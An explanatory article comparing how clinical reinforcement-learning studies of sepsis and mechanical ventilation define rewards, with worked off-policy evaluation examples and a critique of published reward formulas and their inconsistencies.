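# How differing reward definitions affect the comparison of clinical reinforcement-learning studies

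## What is a reward in clinical reinforcement learning, and how is a learned treatment policy scored?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, the reward, and over many rounds it learns which choices bring the most reward in the long run. A doctor similarly treats a patient, observes the response and treats again, often without knowing for days whether the early decisions were good. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to derive treatment rules from hospital records. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies in intensive care from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them about drug doses. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, adds work on cancer, epilepsy, blood sugar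 control and health apps.

A game's rules define the reward, but a hospital record doesn't contain one, so the researcher must write a formula that turns a patient's clinical course into numbers.

### The sepsis task

Sepsis is the field's usual test case. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) define it in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The right amounts are uncertain, and excess fluid can collect in the tissues and later damage organs.

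Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a program to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Their set-up became the convention. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) tabulates 13 sepsis studies, 11 of which divided the patient's stay into four-hour steps in at least some of their experiments. Sun and Tang trace this practice to the AI Clinician. The data usually come from MIMIC-III, a large database from the critical care units of a single hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). It contains vital signs, medications, laboratory results, clinical notes, length of stay and survival.

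The state is a description of the patient at one step. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used 47 features of 19,275 patients. Two measurements are particularly important for rewards. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means worse organ function. Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues run short of oxygen. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* that liver problems and some medications can raise it too.

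The action is the treatment during one step. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make a grid of 25 possible actions. Studies draw the boundaries slightly differently; those of Sun and Tang, for a four-hour step, are these:

| Level | Intravenous fluid over four hours | Highest vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 500 to under 1,000 mL | 0.08 to under 0.20 |
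| 3 | 1,000 to under 2,000 mL | 0.20 to under 0.45 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

A policy is a rule that assigns each state a treatment, or a probability for each of the 25 treatments. The behaviour policy is the treatment pattern of the clinicians whose decisions are in the records. The database contains only the dose each patient received, so researchers have to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities. Sun and Tang estimated them from what clinicians had done for patients in the most similar states.

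Two studies can therefore diverge before either has defined a reward. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and used each cluster as a state. When they changed only the random starting points of the clustering, the new policies matched the first one on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices.

### From reward to return

The simplest reward for sepsis is a terminal reward. Every step earns 0 until the last, where survival earns a positive number and death a negative one, commonly +100 and −100. A study can also add intermediate rewards along the way, for instance for a fall in the SOFA score. Whatever the design, the return is the sum of one patient's rewards over the whole course:

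G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, rₙ is the reward at the last, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. If a survivor's +100 arrives at step 13, the return is about 88 with γ at 0.99 and about 51 with γ at 0.95.

A policy's value is the average return patients would earn under it, and studies report this value as the policy's score. Gottesman and colleagues calculate it for their own cohort, in which 21 per cent of patients died and the average course lasted 13 steps. With γ at 0.95, the clinicians' treatment should score about 0.513 × (79 − 21), or 30. A reader could not tell from this score alone that about four in five patients survived.

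### Why the learning is offline

A chess program can lose a million games while it learns, but a treatment program that learned this way would be experimenting on patients. Gottesman and colleagues assume that nobody should test a new strategy on patients without some evidence that it may improve on current practice. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of the field, describes live evaluation as rarely feasible because of the risk. Clinical studies therefore mostly use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from a fixed set of past records.

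*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset as a list of entries, each containing a state, the treatment given, the reward, and the next state. The states and treatments come from the hospital's data, but the researcher computes the reward.

Many of the algorithms then estimate a Q-value for each pair of state and treatment, meaning the return to expect from giving that treatment now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. They start from arbitrary values and repeatedly move each one towards

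r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state)

If a patient survives and the terminal reward is +100 with γ at 0.99, the Q-value of the last dose moves towards 100, that of the dose before it towards 99, and that of the one before that towards about 98. Credit for the outcome thus spreads backwards through the stay. The outcomes of other patients who passed through the same states raise or lower these values. The finished policy picks the dose with the highest Q-value in each state.

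Learning from fixed records can also overvalue treatments that the records don't contain. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had no comparable untreated patients, so the data could not correct an inflated Q-value for doing nothing. Offline algorithms try to prevent this by keeping the policy close to what clinicians did. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Sun and Tang used, rules out any dose whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold.

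### Scoring a policy from old records

The ban on experiments also applies to testing the finished policy. The records contain the outcomes of the clinicians' decisions, but the researcher wants to know what return the learned policy's decisions would have produced. Estimating that return from past records is called off-policy evaluation (OPE). *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) sorts the methods into three families: importance sampling, direct methods, and hybrids of the two, of which doubly robust estimation is the standard example.

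Importance sampling reweights the patients. A patient whose actual treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen gets a large weight, and a patient who received something else gets a small one. The weight is a product of ratios, one for each step:

w = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(aₙ|sₙ) / b(aₙ|sₙ)]

In this formula, π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that the clinicians give it. Suppose clinicians made two dosing decisions for a patient. The new policy assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the doses they gave, and the clinicians' own probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The ratios are 2 and 1, so the weight is their product, 2.

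Weighted importance sampling then takes the weighted average of the returns of all m patients:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₘGₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Consider three patients with weights 2, 0.5 and 1.5. The first and third survived and have returns of +100; the second died and has a return of −100. To keep the numbers simple, γ is 1. The estimate is

(2 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) + 1.5 × 100) / (2 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 300 / 4 = 75

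The clinicians' own score is the plain average of the three returns, 33.3, because they made the decisions. A study with these figures would report that the new policy scores 75 against the clinicians' 33.3. Komorowski and colleagues based their main claim on this kind of comparison, reporting that the value of the AI Clinician's treatment was on average reliably higher than that of human clinicians.

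The older, unweighted form of importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Here it would give 300 / 3 = 100, the score of a policy under which nobody dies. If the second patient had lived, it would have given 133, which no policy can achieve. Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. Voloshin and colleagues found the weighted form generally more accurate in practice.

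A policy that always picks a single dose is also hard to score, because one mismatch with the dose given makes that step's ratio zero, which makes the patient's whole weight zero. Sun and Tang therefore scored a softened policy, which follows the recommended dose 90 per cent of the time and the clinicians' estimated pattern the other 10 per cent. They also report an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the three patients above, it is 16 / 6.5, or about 2.5. It falls far below the number of records when a few patients have nearly all the weight.

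Direct methods fit a statistical model to the records and use it to estimate the policy's value. One version estimates how patients move from state to state under each treatment, then simulates courses of illness under the new policy. Another, fitted Q evaluation, uses the same backward recursion as the learning algorithm, but values the next state using the doses the new policy would choose there instead of the best available dose. Direct estimates vary less from sample to sample than importance sampling estimates, but they depend on the model's accuracy. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out that if the estimated Q-values do not converge on the true ones as data accumulate, the score does not converge on the policy's true value either.

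Doubly robust estimation, which *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended from one-off decisions to sequences, starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted records. For each patient it computes

V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗwₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

and then averages over patients. V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions for a state and for a treatment in a state, and wₜ is the product of the ratios up to step t. The square bracket is the model's error at that step. Suppose a crude model predicts a return of 60 for all three patients at every step. The direct method alone gives 60. The model was too low by 40 for each survivor and too high by 160 for the patient who died, so the weighted errors are +80, −80 and +60. Their average is 20, and the doubly robust estimate is 80.

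The same records and the same reward have now produced scores of 60, 75 and 80. Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight artificial environments, where they could check each estimate against the true value, and found that no method or family of methods was consistently best. Some studies therefore report several estimates. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four: simulated courses, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Zhao recommends using several estimators but treats agreement among them only as a diagnostic, because they share assumptions. There are also reasons to doubt how well any of them can rank sepsis policies.

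Every estimator uses the reward. Importance sampling averages returns computed from it, a direct method fits values that depend on it, and the doubly robust formula includes it in the error term. The weights depend only on how the two policies choose doses. If the three patients keep their weights but a death earns 0 instead of −100, as in Sun and Tang, the weighted estimate rises from 75 to 87.5, though the treatment and the outcomes are the same.

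The algorithm uses the reward to compute Q-values, and the estimator uses it again to compute returns. These two uses can differ. Sun and Tang trained their policies with a discount factor of 0.99 and scored them with a factor of 1, so their score can be read directly as an estimated percentage of survivors. When a study uses the same formula for both, the score measures the quantity that training maximised, so a good score is weak evidence that the formula was sensible.

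### Who chooses the reward

Researchers choose the reward themselves, and their choices differ even for the same disease and database. The AI Clinician's reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, according to Luo and colleagues. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) keeps the 25 actions and the four-hour steps but uses +1 and −1. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes its sepsis patients from MIMIC-III but builds a running reward from the SOFA score, arguing that this suits sequential treatment better than a purely terminal outcome. Other studies combine risk scores with survival in a composite reward, a weighted sum of several components, and Luo and colleagues found that the weights vary between studies. Some of these differences only change the reward's scale, but others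 reflect disagreements about what treatment should achieve. Zhao's review treats the weights in a composite reward as judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs.

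## How do studies of sepsis treatment define the reward?

Four rewards recur in studies of sepsis: survival alone, survival combined with changes in the SOFA score and lactate, the fall in a patient's predicted risk of death, and the negative of the SOFA score. The researchers behind these rewards overlap. Matthieu Komorowski, who led the AI Clinician study, also co-wrote the papers that set out the SOFA-and-lactate reward and the predicted-risk reward.

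### Survival alone

Komorowski and colleagues gave no reward until the end of a patient's record, then +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and −100 if not. They set the discount factor at 0.99 so that a late death would count nearly as much as an early one. They tested the finished policy on a second database, which had no 90-day follow-up, so there they used death in hospital instead.

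Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave their fullest defence of rewarding 90-day survival in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics who wanted more attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. They argued that 90-day survival is what matters to patients, and cited evidence that treating for better blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can worsen long-term survival. They noted that doctors often give extra fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which may harm the organs later.

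A binary outcome reward gives the algorithm only one number for a whole stay. Luo and colleagues object that it leaves out deterioration, abnormal vital signs and the speed of the disease, and that such a sparse reward makes it harder to tell which doses contributed to the outcome. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 review, binary rewards are simpler and less likely to be badly specified, but the algorithm needs more data to learn from them, and off-policy estimates vary more.

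Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, also based the reward only on survival, giving +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. They counted deaths in hospital instead of deaths within 90 days because too many factors missing from the data could affect a patient over three months. Sun and Tang, among others, still based the reward only on survival in 2025.

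### Survival with SOFA and lactate

Later in 2017 much the same team added intermediate rewards. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used this formula at each four-hour step:

r = −0.025 × U − 0.125 × (SOFAₜ₊₁ − SOFAₜ) − 2 × tanh(lactateₜ₊₁ − lactateₜ)

U is 1 if the SOFA score has stayed the same and is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. The reward at the end of the record is +15 if the patient survived the stay in intensive care and −15 if the patient died.

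The team wanted to reward every improvement in a patient's health and penalise every decline, and they regarded SOFA and lactate as the best indicators of health. They also wanted to penalise high SOFA scores themselves, but the formula barely does so, because a patient who stays at 20 receives the same penalty of 0.025 per step as a patient who stays at 2.

They explained their choice of constants only by saying that they had "experimented with multiple parameters" and wanted the intermediate rewards to stay too small to outweigh the terminal one. They applied tanh to the change in lactate because the largest changes were far bigger than the average, and this caps the lactate term at 2 in either direction.

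Other studies reused the formula. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) has the same three terms and ±15, and Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) copied every constant in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*. *medDreamer* (2025) keeps the three terms and adds a terminal reward for survival. Luo and colleagues present the formula as one of two typical rewards based on clinical risk scores.

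### The predicted risk of death

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also wanted to reduce deaths, but found mortality hard to optimise. It becomes known only after a long series of decisions, and any of them may have been responsible. They therefore trained a neural network to predict the probability of death, p, from a patient's current measurements, and rewarded each fall in the prediction:

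r = ln[pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] − ln[pₜ₊₁ / (1 − pₜ₊₁)]

If p is the predicted probability of death, the odds of death are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Peng and colleagues preferred log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. The rewards lay between −3 and 3 over more than 186,000 steps. The discount factor was 0.99, and each step was again four hours long.

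Because of the logarithm, reductions in risk that prevent very different numbers of deaths can earn the same reward. A fall in risk from 40 to 30 per cent means ten fewer expected deaths among 100 patients and earns 0.44. A fall from 4 to 2.6 per cent also earns 0.44, but means only one or two fewer expected deaths.

The network classified 73.1 per cent of test cases correctly, and its errors become errors in the reward. Peng and colleagues left the patient's history out of the prediction to make it easier for clinicians to interpret. They acknowledge that they optimized their policies for accumulated low risk rather than survival itself, and explain that they could not have evaluated the policies reliably on mortality.

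Some researchers use a network to fix the reward before training the treatment policy. Others try to learn the reward from clinicians' decisions, which raises different problems.

### The SOFA score with a minus sign

The shortest formula in the field is

r = −SOFAₜ₊₁

*Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) defines the reward at each step as the negative of the patient's next SOFA score, so the best possible return is zero. The paper's reason for this choice is that SOFA measures a septic patient's condition directly and in a clinically meaningful way. It used data on 16,356 patients from MIMIC-III and a discount factor of 0.8. With four-hour steps, this means a score one day ahead counts about 26 per cent as much as a score now, compared with 94 per cent for a discount factor of 0.99. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical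 Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) also uses the SOFA score as its reward, on the same database.

Rewards based on SOFA scores vary between studies. *TECM* (2025), a study of the anticoagulant heparin in surgical sepsis, computes the reward from the SOFA scores at two successive steps and sets it to −15 just before a death. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) smooths the jumps between whole SOFA points and adds a penalty for vasopressor use. Its policy must also keep lactate within a safety limit, which is separate from the reward because the reward might not capture every dangerous state.

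A SOFA-based reward can also penalise treatment directly. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* points out that the clinical score uses the vasopressor dose to grade the circulation, so it depends on the doctor's actions as well as the patient's condition. A higher dose can raise the score, and so lower the reward, before the drug has had time to help. This penalty may be sensible if the dose indicates how badly the circulation is failing, but it also creates an incentive to withhold vasopressors that is unrelated to their effect.

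### One patient under four rewards

Consider a patient who survives, with these measurements at four successive times:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Predicted risk of death | 40% | 30% | 25% | 20% |

Without discounting, the four rewards give:

| | Survival alone (±100) | SOFA, lactate and survival | Fall in log-odds of death | Negative SOFA |
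|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 0.44 | −6 |
| Step 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.25 | −6 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.29 | −5 |
| Survival | +100 | +15 | none | none |
| **Return** | **100** | **18.72** | **0.98** | **−17** |
| Return if the patient had died instead | −100 | −11.28 | 0.98 | −17 |

With the SOFA-and-lactate reward, step 1 gives 0.25 for the SOFA score (0.125 × 2) plus 1.52 for lactate (2 × tanh(1)). The table adds the +15 to the last intermediate reward, as Luo and colleagues do in their version of the formula. If the +15 replaced that reward, the return would be 17.67.

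In the log-odds column, each step's reward is the old log-odds minus the new. The values in between cancel when the rewards are added, so the return is the log-odds of the first prediction, 40 per cent, minus the log-odds of the last, 20 per cent.

The bottom row shows a larger disagreement than the differences in scale. Suppose a second patient has identical measurements but dies suddenly after the last one. The survival reward drops by 200 and the SOFA-and-lactate reward by 30. The other two do not change because their formulas don't include the outcome. Their link to survival depends entirely on how well the measurements track the risk of death. Most dying patients get worse first, which would lower these rewards.

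The negative SOFA reward can rank an early death above survival, because the penalties stop when the record ends. A patient whose score jumps to 16 and who dies after one step has a return of −16, slightly better than the survivor's −17. A researcher can prevent this by adding a separate penalty for death or by continuing to apply the SOFA penalties after it.

### How much is a point of lactate worth?

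Over the three steps, the survivor's SOFA score fell by 3 points and lactate by 2 mmol/L. In the SOFA-and-lactate formula, lactate contributed 3.37 to the intermediate reward and SOFA contributed 0.35. A 1 mmol/L fall in lactate in one step adds 1.52, while a one-point fall in SOFA adds 0.125, so SOFA would have to fall by about 12 points, half its range, to add as much.

It is hard to find a justification for this ratio. Raghu and colleagues gave reasons for limiting the size of the terms, but not for making lactate count so much more than SOFA. Lin and colleagues reused the numbers without a new argument. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) calls them tunable parameters and takes their values from the 2017 work. *medDreamer* attributes its weights to clinicians, which gives them a clinical source but does not justify any particular ratio.

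The weights may have been chosen so that the extremes roughly match, though the original paper does not argue this. A SOFA score could in theory move by 24 points in one step, which would be worth 3, and the lactate term cannot exceed 2. But SOFA ordinarily moves by a point or two per step, so its theoretical maximum is a poor guide to how the terms compare in practice. Lactate is also an odd measurement to favour so heavily, since it can rise for reasons other than oxygen shortage. Some values may also be estimates, because Lin and colleagues filled gaps in their records from the nearest comparable data. A policy could therefore in principle earn reward for a fall in lactate that nobody measured.

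Other studies changed the weights of these terms or dropped some of them. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses −0.1 times the current SOFA score, −1 times its change and −2 times the tanh of the lactate change, with ±25 depending on survival in intensive care. A one-unit change in lactate therefore counts as much as a change of about one and a half SOFA points, instead of 12. The paper reports trying several settings before choosing one. In *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) dropped lactate. They gave 0.6 for each point by which SOFA fell and ±24 depending on 90-day survival. They took both values from earlier work and listed the narrowness of their reward among the study's limitations.

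These weights also determine how much survival counts relative to organ function. With ±15, the difference between survival and death is 30, which equals 240 one-point improvements in SOFA. The same calculation gives 80 points for Wu and colleagues, and 50 for the 2022 paper, ignoring its running penalty for a high score. None of the three describes its weights as a judgement about how much organ function is worth a life, but a policy will follow those weights when it faces a trade-off between survival and organ function.

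The tanh function causes a further problem by making gradual changes count for more than sudden ones. If lactate jumps by 5 mmol/L in one step, the total reward falls by 2.0. If lactate then drops by 1 mmol/L in each of the next five steps, the total rises by 7.6, leaving a net gain of 5.6 when lactate is back where it started. Similarly, a fall from 12 to 2 mmol/L in ten equal steps adds 15.2, enough to cancel the −15 for a death, even though the cap keeps each lactate reward small. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* makes the related criticism that the formula is not among the reward changes known to leave the best policy unaffected, so adding the intermediate terms may alter what the algorithm learns.

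### Variants in print

The table below sets the main versions side by side. A dash marks a value missing from the study's description of its reward.

| Study | Components | Weights | Which deaths count | Discount factor | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, May 2017 | survival | ±15 | in hospital | — | 4 hours |
| Raghu and colleagues, November 2017 | unchanged SOFA; SOFA change; tanh of lactate change; survival | −0.025; −0.125; −2; ±15 | in intensive care | — | 4 hours |
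| Komorowski and colleagues, 2018 | survival | ±100 | within 90 days | 0.99 | 4 hours |
| Peng and colleagues, 2019 | fall in log-odds of predicted death | 1 | none directly | 0.99 | 4 hours |
| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022 | SOFA level; SOFA change; tanh of lactate change; survival | −0.1; −1; −2; ±25 | in intensive care | — | — |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | fall in SOFA; survival | 0.6; ±24 | within 90 days | — | 4 hours |
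| *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, 2024 | as Raghu, November 2017 | −0.025; −0.125; −2; ±15 | within 90 days | — | — |
| Luo and colleagues, 2024 | as Raghu, November 2017 | −0.025; −0.125; −2; ±15 | in hospital | — | 4 hours |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, 2025 | next SOFA score | −1 | none | 0.8 | 4 hours |

Luo and colleagues also tested a reward built on NEWS2, an early warning score for hospital patients.

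Anyone who rebuilds these rewards should check the published equations against the surrounding text. The equation in Peng and colleagues contains an extra factor, and only their description in words gives the version above. The lactate term printed in the 2022 paper subtracts a value from itself, so it always equals zero. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* prints the lactate coefficient in front of the SOFA change as well, which, taken literally, would make each SOFA point worth 2 instead of 0.125.

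Some differences in the table are only differences of scale. When survival is the sole component, ±100, ±15 and ±1 express the same preference. If a study adds intermediate rewards based on SOFA and lactate, however, raising the terminal reward from 15 to 25 gives survival more weight relative to those measures. The studies differ most in what they count as a good outcome: survival to a certain date, better organ function, or a lower estimated risk of death.

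### Which deaths count

Researchers have given practical reasons for changing the mortality window. Luo and colleagues switched from 90-day to in-hospital death on clinical advice, to tie outcomes more closely to treatment. This is reasonable, since the usual record covers only about 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, and much can happen to a patient in the following three months. But under the in-hospital rule, a patient who goes home and dies there a month later is recorded as a success, whereas Komorowski and colleagues wanted to count that death.

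The choice of which deaths to count changes the reward for many patients. Of the 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions in the AI Clinician study, 7.4 per cent ended in death in intensive care and 11.3 per cent in death in hospital, while 18.9 per cent of patients had died by day 90. With a reward of ±100 and no discounting, the clinicians' average return would be about 85, 77 or 62 respectively, for the same patients and treatment. Moving from in-hospital to 90-day death changes the final reward for at least about 1,300 of these admissions. The algorithm then assigns a lower value to the doses these patients received, so the learned policy can change along with the score. Komorowski and colleagues found that their model also performed well in MIMIC-III when they trained it on hospital mortality. This supports the method but does not establish that the two versions would recommend the same doses.

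*Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another window, counting a death only if it came within 48 hours of the patient's last observation, which gives a mortality of 9.2 per cent in a cohort of 19,418. The November 2017 study by Raghu and colleagues is ambiguous because it names in-hospital mortality as the outcome of interest but describes the reward in terms of surviving the stay in intensive care.

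### The length of a step

Nearly all these studies use four-hour steps, which hides how much some of the rewards depend on step length. A patient who spends a day with a SOFA score of 6 has a return of −36 under the negative SOFA reward with four-hour steps, and −144 with one-hour steps. Under the SOFA-and-lactate formula, a steady 2 mmol/L fall in lactate over four hours gives a total reward of 1.9 with one four-hour step and 3.7 with four one-hour steps. The survival reward does not depend on step length unless it is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward one day away keeps 94 per cent of its value with four-hour steps and 79 per cent with one-hour steps. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem by defining its reward per unit of physical time.

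## Do rewards differ as much in other areas of medicine?

Rewards differ as much in mechanical ventilation. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone, but it can injure the lungs. Doctors must choose its settings and decide when to remove it. Between 2017 and 2025, five research groups published five different rewards for these decisions. Researchers agree more closely when a treatment has a single measurable target, such as a blood sugar level, but they must still decide how much each departure from the target matters.

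### Coming off the ventilator

Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, studied when to take patients off the ventilator. Waiting too long raises the risk of pneumonia and delirium, while acting too early can mean putting the breathing tube back in. Every ten minutes, their program chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to give. One part of the reward covers vital signs:

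C₁ × Σ [σ(v − v_min) − σ(v − v_max) + ½] − C₂ × max(0, |v′ − v| / v − 0.2)

Here v is a measurement such as heart rate, v′ is its value at the next step, and v_min and v_max are the limits of the desired range. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is close to 0 when x is far below zero and close to 1 when x is far above it. A measurement therefore adds about 1.5 × C₁ to the reward when it is well inside its range and about 0.5 × C₁ when it is far outside. The C₂ term reduces the reward when a measurement changes by more than 20 per cent in one step.

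The rest of the reward depends on the ventilator:

| Ventilator now | Ventilator at next step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | C₃, minus C₅ for each failed criterion |
| off | off | C₄, minus C₅ for each failed criterion |
| on | on | C₆ |
| off | on | −C₇ |

The criteria are limits on blood oxygen and on the level of ventilator support. Prasad and colleagues say that each extra hour on the ventilator reduces the reward, so C₆ must be negative.

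This reward does not include death. Prasad and colleagues excluded patients who did not leave hospital successfully, reasoning that deaths in intensive care largely reflect factors other than weaning. If the formula takes raw measurements, it also weights vital signs very unequally. A rise in heart rate from 120 to 140, past the limit of 130, lowers the reward by about 1 × C₁, while a fall in blood pH from 7.4 to a life-threatening 7.0 lowers it by at most 0.1 × C₁, because pH varies over such a small range.

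Prasad and colleagues give no values for the seven weights and concede that their results are sensitive to them. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) kept the same components and varied the weights. With equal weights, the learned policy matched doctors' combined ventilation and sedation decisions 53.5 per cent of the time. With three random sets of weights, it matched them between 14.1 and 23.5 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore agree on every component and still get very different policies, although a closer match to doctors' decisions does not make a policy better for patients. Yu and colleagues also kept every weight between 0 and 1, so C₆ is positive and their printed formula, taken literally, rewards time on the ventilator, though they describe that term as a cost.

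### Choosing the settings

The other four groups worked on the ventilator's settings. The main settings are the tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath), the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lungs partly inflated between breaths, and the share of oxygen in the air.

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built VentAI, which chooses among seven levels of each ventilator setting. They used the AI Clinician's reward, which is +100 for survival and −100 for death, and counted deaths in hospital or within 90 days. They justified basing the reward on mortality by citing evidence that links it to ventilator injury. They also suggested that a reward for avoiding lung injury might tie the score more closely to the ventilator settings.

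VentAI's estimated return was 83.3, against 51.1 for the clinicians. The clinicians' figure is surprisingly low, since 15.8 per cent of patients in the main cohort had died by day 90, which gives an average return of 68.4 before discounting. Discounting may explain some of the difference, but 51.1 is also a model's estimate of the clinicians' performance. Peine and colleagues report that their best policy beat this estimate by 42.6 points and the clinicians' observed behaviour by 22.6, so using observed behaviour as the baseline nearly halves the advantage.

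Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also wanted patients to survive for 90 days. They expected a program to learn poorly from a single reward at the end, so their system, DeepVent, has an intermediate reward as well:

- at the last step, r = +1 for survival or −1 for death
- at every earlier step, r = (A′ − A) / (A_max − A_min)

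A is the patient's current score on a modified APACHE II, a severity score in which higher is worse, and A′ is the score at the next step. Kondrup and colleagues removed the oxygen setting and the breathing rate from the score because a policy could otherwise have earned reward just by choosing normal-looking settings, even for a patient who needed extra oxygen. The printed formula rewards a rise in severity, which is presumably a misprint, since they wanted to encourage improvement.

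Kondrup and colleagues trained DeepVent with a discount factor of 0.75 per four-hour step, and a full course lasted 72 hours, or 18 steps. At the first step, the reward for survival is worth 0.75¹⁷ of its full size, or less than 1 per cent. Early decisions in a full-length course therefore depend almost entirely on the severity score, although the stated goal is 90-day survival.

Kondrup and colleagues compared policies on survival alone, leaving out the intermediate reward. The clinicians scored 0.502, a policy trained on survival alone scored 0.729, and one trained on both rewards scored 0.743, so training with the intermediate reward added little. Using the same endpoint for all three makes the comparison fairer. Scores this high suggest that the evaluation used a discount factor well above 0.75.

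*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward that combines survival to hospital discharge with two targets. The targets are an oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen) between 94 and 98 per cent and a mean blood pressure between 70 and 80 mm Hg. Survival adds a to the reward, and death subtracts a/2. At each earlier step, meeting the blood pressure target adds b and missing it subtracts b/2. The oxygen target works the same way, with c in place of b. Liu and colleagues tuned a, b and c during training.

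The penalty for missing the oxygen target is half the reward for meeting it, so a patient who meets it more than a third of the time gains reward on average. In the test data, patients under the clinicians' care met the target 40.5 per cent of the time. An extra step on the ventilator therefore tended to add to the oxygen reward, although Prasad and colleagues wanted to penalise extra time.

The learned policies also differed. VentAI recommended small breaths and moderately raised PEEP more often than clinicians did, while the policy of Liu and colleagues favoured large breaths and low PEEP. The rewards may have contributed to this difference, but the studies also differed in their patients, algorithms and descriptions of the patient's state.

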